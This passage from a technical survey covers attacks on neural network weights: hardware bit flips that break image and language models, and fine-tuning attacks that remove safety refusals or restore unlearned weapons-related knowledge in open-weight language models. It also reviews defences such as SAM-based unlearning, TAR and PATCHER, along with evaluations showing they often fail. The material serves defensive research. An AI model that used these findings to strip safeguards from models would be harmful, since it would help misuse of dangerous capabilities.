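Stutz and colleagues had more success with a stronger inner maximization. Their attack is the counterpart of projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes gradient steps uphill on the weights and, after each one, goes back to the nearest set of weights that the flip budget allows. For training, they ran ten such steps per update with a budget of 160 flips and clipped the weights at 0.05. The next table gives clean error and the worst error over 80 runs of the attack, in percent:

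| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 4.9 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 5.3 | 20.5 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Clipping, random training | 5.4 | 14.7 | 33.9 | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| Clipping, adversarial training | 5.5 | 15.2 | 26.2 | 55.1 | 77.4 |

Adversarial training lowers the error at 320 flips from 91% to 26%, while raising clean error by about 0.6 points. Random training does almost as well at 320 flips and slightly better at 160 and 480. This is unusual, since random input perturbations do little for adversarial robustness, and Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from random weight perturbations in AWP.

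The amount of noise probably explains the difference. Training with random flips used a flip rate of 2%, or about 880,000 flips per update, of which 110,000 hit the most significant bits. The attacker can make at most 640 flips. Training on random noise can replace training on worst-case noise if the random noise is more than a thousand times larger and the network can still learn under it.

The advantage of adversarial training was clearer on MNIST. At 240 flips, the error was 81.2% after random training and 41.7% after adversarial training. Training against attacks targeting a randomly chosen class lowered the error further, to 31.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training was the best defence at 160 flips, with an error of 61.1%, but every method had failed by 240 flips.

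These errors are lower bounds on the worst case, because no attack solves the inner maximization exactly. With clipping alone, the search by Rakin and colleagues raised the error to 25.0% at 320 flips, and the newer attack raised it to 60.8% when restricted to the first layer. When the newer attack could change all layers, it reached only 35.2%, even though it could still have chosen the same first-layer flips. The search over all layers evidently missed this stronger set of flips, and a better search might raise the error above any figure in the table.

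### Binary weights

One defense against flips in high-value bits is to use weights that have none. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with binary weights, each a single bit that stores only a sign. A flip then reverses the weight's sign but cannot make it larger than the others. They also tried a looser version called piece-wise clustering. The original attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a defended ResNet-20 as an undefended one, and 480.1 times as many for a VGG-11.

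Using fewer bits per weight usually lowers clean accuracy. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, reducing weights to 2 or 3 bits already raised the clean error on CIFAR-10 by one or two points. The drop in accuracy at one bit depends on the network, and using a wider network can offset some of it.

Attackers soon adapted to these defences. *T-BFA* (2020) describes a targeted attack that makes a network misclassify images into a class the attacker chooses, rather than just raising the loss. It succeeded more than 97% of the time against both binary weights and clustering, with tens of flips or fewer. Binary weights increased the number of flips needed about fivefold, and clustering about twofold. According to Stutz and colleagues, the number needed to break one binary network fell from 541 to 35.

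The original attack needed an average of 2,253 flips to break a network that had random training with clipping. That figure should be compared with 541, not 35, because the original attack is the weaker one. When Stutz and colleagues tested targeted attacks in their own evaluation, 640 flips brought the same kind of network close to chance accuracy.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that chooses which sign bits to flip without using any images or running an optimization. On a binary ResNet-18, three flips reduced accuracy by 61% and five by 90%. The paper concludes that binarization alone offers "negligible protection".

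### Whether a flat loss helps

SAM looks only at the loss within 0.05 of the weights, and the curvature there is a poor guide to the loss after one weight changes by 1.28, which is 26 times further away. If the loss were a perfect parabola along that weight, flatness should help. The change would raise the loss by 0.8 at a curvature of 1 and by 20 at a curvature of 24, the largest eigenvalues that Foret and colleagues measured with and without SAM, respectively.

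The most direct evidence comes from *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), which trains networks to have lower curvature and then flips their bits. A single flip was 25% to 50% less likely to reduce these networks to random guessing. The training flattened the loss mainly in the later layers and less in the first two convolutional layers. In Rakin and colleagues' VGG16, chosen flips did the most damage in those early layers.

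A reduction of 25% to 50% helps against accidental bit flips, but it helps much less against an attacker who can search for the bits that are still vulnerable, since flipping one of them may be enough.

No one appears to have published a test of standard SAM or AWP against deliberately chosen bit flips. The closest earlier result is from Sun and colleagues, whose training method helped against worst-case weight changes of $L_2$ length 0.2. The sign flip in the 8-bit example changes the weights by more than six times that length.

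*SAMSON* (2022) adapts SAM to hardware that saves energy but makes the weights noisy. It scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size and the range of weights in its layer. This suits bit errors, because the layer's range determines how far a flip moves a weight. *LEAN* (2026) also aims for error tolerance through the training loss, by changing how sensitivity is distributed among the weights.

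Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, took a different route and penalized a bound on the damage. They let every weight in a layer change by at most $\tau$ and calculate how far this can shift the difference between two class scores. If only the last layer changes and $z$ is its input, the shift is at most

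$$2\tau\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

For earlier layers, the bound is also multiplied by the norms of all later layers. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus this worst-case shift and a penalty on the norms.

In their main experiment, on MNIST, they attacked the weights with 200 steps of PGD. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, their method had about twice the robust accuracy of ordinary training. It also lost a third as much accuracy when the weights were rounded to 2 bits. Simply training on PGD-perturbed weights was not effective, similar to the failed attempt by Rakin and colleagues.

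These tests used small continuous changes, and the bound fits bit flips badly. For $z=(1,2,0.5)$ and $\tau=0.01$, the value Tsai and colleagues trained with, the bound is 0.07. At a scale of 0.01, this $\tau$ covers flipping the lowest bit of every weight in the layer at once, but not flipping a single sign bit. Covering one sign flip would take $\tau=1.28$. The bound would then be 8.96, because it lets every weight move that far, while a single sign flip can shift a score by at most 2.56. Training against such a large set would therefore require much more robustness than the threat does.

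Stutz and colleagues report that clipping the weights protects against small changes to all of them as well as against bit flips, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness can still go together. Clipping does both because it makes the network depend less on any single weight. A low loss in a small ball around the weights does not guarantee this lower dependence.

### Graphics cards and language models

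Most large models run on graphics cards, whose memory differs from that of ordinary processors and long seemed harder to attack. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a common workstation card, and used them to lower the accuracy of neural networks. Other researchers then showed that such flips can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

NVIDIA mainly recommends switching on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a wrong bit. Common codes cannot repair several errors in the same word, however. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence for these cards.

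The networks also proved more fragile than the 2019 experiments indicated. *SBFA* (2025) reduced several language models to near-zero accuracy by flipping one chosen bit, at more than one numerical precision. The critical bits were spread over many layers and types of weight, so protecting one component would not be enough. A flip chosen on one task usually hurt performance on other tasks too.

To choose bits this way, an attacker needs the weights, which anyone can download for open models. Systems built on these models are also at risk. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) chose bits in language models and then flipped the same bits in models that add image input to them. Without a new search, the flips cut the accuracy of the combined models by at least half in the configurations tested.

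Quantization protects less than the work on 8-bit weights implies. Quantized models usually keep a few sets of parameters at high precision, such as the biases of image networks and the normalization weights of language models. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that in six image networks, a flip in a typical high-precision bias changed the squared class scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in typical 8-bit weights. Four language models showed the same weakness. An attack on these high-precision parameters succeeded in up to 98.7% of runs, even though the attacker did not know their values. Stutz and colleagues had quantized everything, including biases and normalization, so their results do not show what happens when a developer keeps these parameters at high precision.

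Retraining a large language model to tolerate bit flips would be expensive, so *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. The paper also tested the language model OPT-125M with random flips in 0.03% of the bits in its 8-bit weights. The model kept working in 474 of 500 runs. In the other 26, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose above 100, which the paper counts as a catastrophic failure. In the failures they traced, the researchers found single flips that could cause the failure alone.

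If each failure came from one critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% at a flip rate of 0.03% would mean that only about 180 of the model's hundreds of millions of bits are critical. One random flip would almost never hit one. A defence that made half of them harmless would roughly halve the rate of accidental failures, but an attacker with a good search would still have about 90 to choose from.

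## Fine-tuning as an attack on the weights of language models

Anyone who holds a language model's weights can train them further, and a short run on harmful examples is often enough to undo the developer's safety training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) slows such attacks, and training against simulated fine-tuning can slow them more. In tests from 2026, most of these protections still failed when the attacker trained for longer or tried several settings.

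### Protection that has to survive further training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge (unlearning). A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests and watch for misuse. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and only the protection built into them remains. Fine-tuning on ten harmful prompts with matching answers can be enough to remove refusals, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) give a legal reason to protect the weights, which is that a developer whose model is easy to turn to harm may have failed to take reasonable care.

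The attack is a weight perturbation $v$, the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the released ones. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, unlike a bit-flip attack, which makes large changes to a few. The altered model only has to remain useful, whereas an altered image has to look unchanged to a person, so Tamirisa and colleagues limit the attacker's computation instead of the size of $v$. They assume that no attacker will use a large fraction of the computation that the original training took, since such an attacker could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

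### SAM-based unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do limit the size of $v$, which leads them to SAM. Unlearning minimizes a forget loss $L_f$, which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, plus $\lambda$ times a retain loss $L_r$, the ordinary loss on other text. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model on a few of the forgotten texts, which raises $L_f$ again. If the attacker can move the weights by at most $\rho$, the defender's problem is

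$$\min_w\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}L_f(w+v)+\lambda L_r(w)\Big].$$

Each update adds the SAM gradient of the forget loss to $\lambda$ times the ordinary gradient of $L_r$, so it needs three gradient computations instead of two.

The main benchmark was the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that has forgotten the subject should score about that. Fan and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with seven billion weights, and added SAM with $\rho=0.01$ to three unlearning methods. NPO treats the forget texts as answers to avoid, GradDiff raises the ordinary loss on them, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in percent, so lower is better for the defender:

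| Method | Before the attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random perturbations | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Without SAM, fine-tuning on 60 texts brings the NPO model almost back to where it was before unlearning, a rise of 37 points. With SAM, the rise is still 29 points. SAM does better against repeated training on the same 20 texts, limiting the rise to 15 points. SAM also lowers NPO's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44% to 42%.

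SAM helps RMU least. RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 instead of only 5 to 7 made the RMU model more resistant, which suggests that the uncertainty set should cover the weights an attacker can change.

The second benchmark, MUSE, measures whether a model can still reproduce texts it was meant to forget. On the Harry Potter books, unlearning cut the score for verbatim recall from 99.6 to 0. Relearning raised it to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. On BBC news articles, the original score was 58.3, and relearning brought it back to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it.

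Increasing the radius to $\rho=0.1$ lowered verbatim recall of the books after relearning to 53.0, but the score for knowledge that the model should have kept also fell, from 35 to 24. Fan and colleagues say that such a large perturbation stops the model from forgetting properly, but their figures suggest that it damages retained knowledge instead, since both forgetting scores were still zero before the attack.

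### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

A radius of 0.01 is tiny compared with the distance that fine-tuning covers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, list typical settings for a model with eight billion weights: 1,000 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The length of that step is about

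$$2\times10^{-5}\times\sqrt{8\times10^9}\approx1.8,$$

or 180 times the radius. If 1,000 steps of this length pointed in unrelated directions, they would end about 57 from the start, and if they all pointed the same way, about 1,800.

The direction of an attack matters as well as its length, but a relearning attack starts in roughly the direction that SAM guards against, since both follow a gradient that brings the forgotten knowledge back. With settings like these, the attacker's first step leaves the ball. SAM's gains in the table must then come from flattening that happens to extend beyond the ball, which the objective does not guarantee. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to every defence built on a bounded perturbation.

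### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues put the fine-tuning itself into the inner problem. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data during training and then adjusts the original so that the copy comes out safe. If $A(w)$ stands for the weights after an attack $A$ that starts from $w$, the objective is

$$\min_w\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb E_A\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(w))\big]+\lambda_r L_r(w).$$

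The average is over a list of attacks with different data, each up to 64 steps long. There is no maximum over $v$ and no radius.

For removing knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over possible next words. This eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run. With the more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which it dropped quickly.

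The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last two columns cover subjects the model was meant to retain.

| WMDP subject | No defence | Best other method, attacked | TAR, before attacks | TAR, attacked | Kept subjects, no defence | Kept subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
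| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In these tests, TAR resisted attacks nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, but it lowered scores by 8 to 13 points on the subjects the model should have kept. Protecting refusals was harder. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

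The protection also depends on which attacks are included in training. One kind of attack trains the model first on harmless text and then on the forbidden subject. Biosecurity accuracy after this attack was 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of training and 29.7% when they included it. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one, but it also means that an attack nobody thought of may work.

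### The derivative through the inner steps

TAR treats the change $A(w)-w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, as SAM does with $v$. Suppose the simulated attack takes $K$ plain gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, and let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $t$. The exact gradient of the defender's loss is

$$(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(w_K).$$

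TAR keeps only the last factor because the exact version needs a Hessian-vector product at the intermediate weights of every inner step. Storing 64 copies of an eight-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes about a terabyte, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on the eight graphics cards that Tamirisa and colleagues used.

The error grows with the length of the attack. In a direction where the attacker's loss has curvature $h$, with $\eta h=0.01$, the factor that the first-order gradient omits is 0.99 after one step, 0.53 after 64 and 0.007 after 500. A long attack ends near the minimum along that direction wherever it starts, so the defender's choice of starting point hardly matters there. At 500 steps, the first-order gradient therefore overstates the defender's influence by a factor of about 150.

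Danskin's theorem cannot justify the shortcut in TAR, even for a perfect attacker, because the theorem requires the inner problem to maximize the same loss that the outer problem minimizes. Fan and colleagues' objective has that form, but in TAR the attacker lowers its own prediction loss while the defender's objective uses entropy.

The 2026 paper on scaling train-time attacks gives a bound on the error. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the real attack, with $K\le T$, let $M_a$ and $M_d$ be upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's loss, and let $G$ limit the ratio of their gradients. For small $\eta$, the relative error of the first-order gradient is at most about

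$$\eta\,\big[M_aT+M_dG\,(T-K)\big].$$

Simulating longer attacks removes the second term, but the first, which comes from dropping the derivative, remains even when $K=T$. At the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 2,000 steps that the paper uses for its test attacks, the first term exceeds 1 unless $M_a$ is below 50. An error of 1 or more means the update may not help. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW.

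### Reusing one long attack

The same paper proposes a method, PATCHER, that makes long simulated attacks affordable. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total displacement $v$. For the next 1,000 updates it keeps this $v$ and minimizes

$$\alpha L_s(w+v)+(1-\alpha)L_s(w),$$

where $L_s$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha=0.5$. It then simulates a new attack, 15 times in all. This is close to a SAM update with a much longer perturbation that stays the same for many batches. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on separate graphics cards.

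PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack ran for 50 steps. The benefit rose quickly up to 300 steps, then levelled off. Recomputing $v$ more often also helped. Harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection succeeded 8.8% of the time with a new attack every 200 updates, compared with 18.2% with one every 1,000.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and 2,000-step attacks with data from three collections. PATCHER had trained against the first. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded afterwards, on two test sets:

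| Attacker's data | AdvBench, ordinary safety training | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

The protection is strong against familiar data but much weaker against Toxic-DPO, and a real attacker can choose which data to use. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the same comparison, with 91.2% on AdvBench in the first row. A competing group obtained that figure on a different model, so it is better evidence of how poorly TAR transfers to new settings than of how well it can work.

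### How long the protections last

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and *Representation Noising* (2024), a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist. Changing only the random order of the attacker's data made both defences fail in some runs. Using other standard training software, changing the training settings slightly, or changing the prompt format in the final test could also overturn the published results.

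The developers of both methods confirm part of this. *Representation Noising* reports that the defence survived three passes over the harmful data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another. Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of their problem to a bug that had limited their tests to data orders that also occurred in training. After they fixed it, TAR still held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but at 1,000 steps the outcome varied with the order of the data.

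Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences, including the SAM-based unlearning of Fan and colleagues, to four open models, and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. The average rise was 0.37 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. This average doesn't show whether the defences slowed the attack, but on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, they made almost no difference to the final score, with all six defended models ending within 0.013 of the undefended one.

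One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B-beta throughout. VAA also trains against bounded weight changes, so the protection can last even after fine-tuning moves the weights outside the protected region. Other exceptions were runs in which the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. The test is also not quite fair to SAM-based unlearning, because Fan and colleagues designed it to remove knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers.

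Attacks do even more damage when the attacker searches over settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model, including one defended with TAR and four with other defences, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one of these attacks. They also cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while the best result to hold up in outside testing is several hundred.

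Even thousands of fine-tuning steps would take little time or money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. The paper identifies only one frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss.
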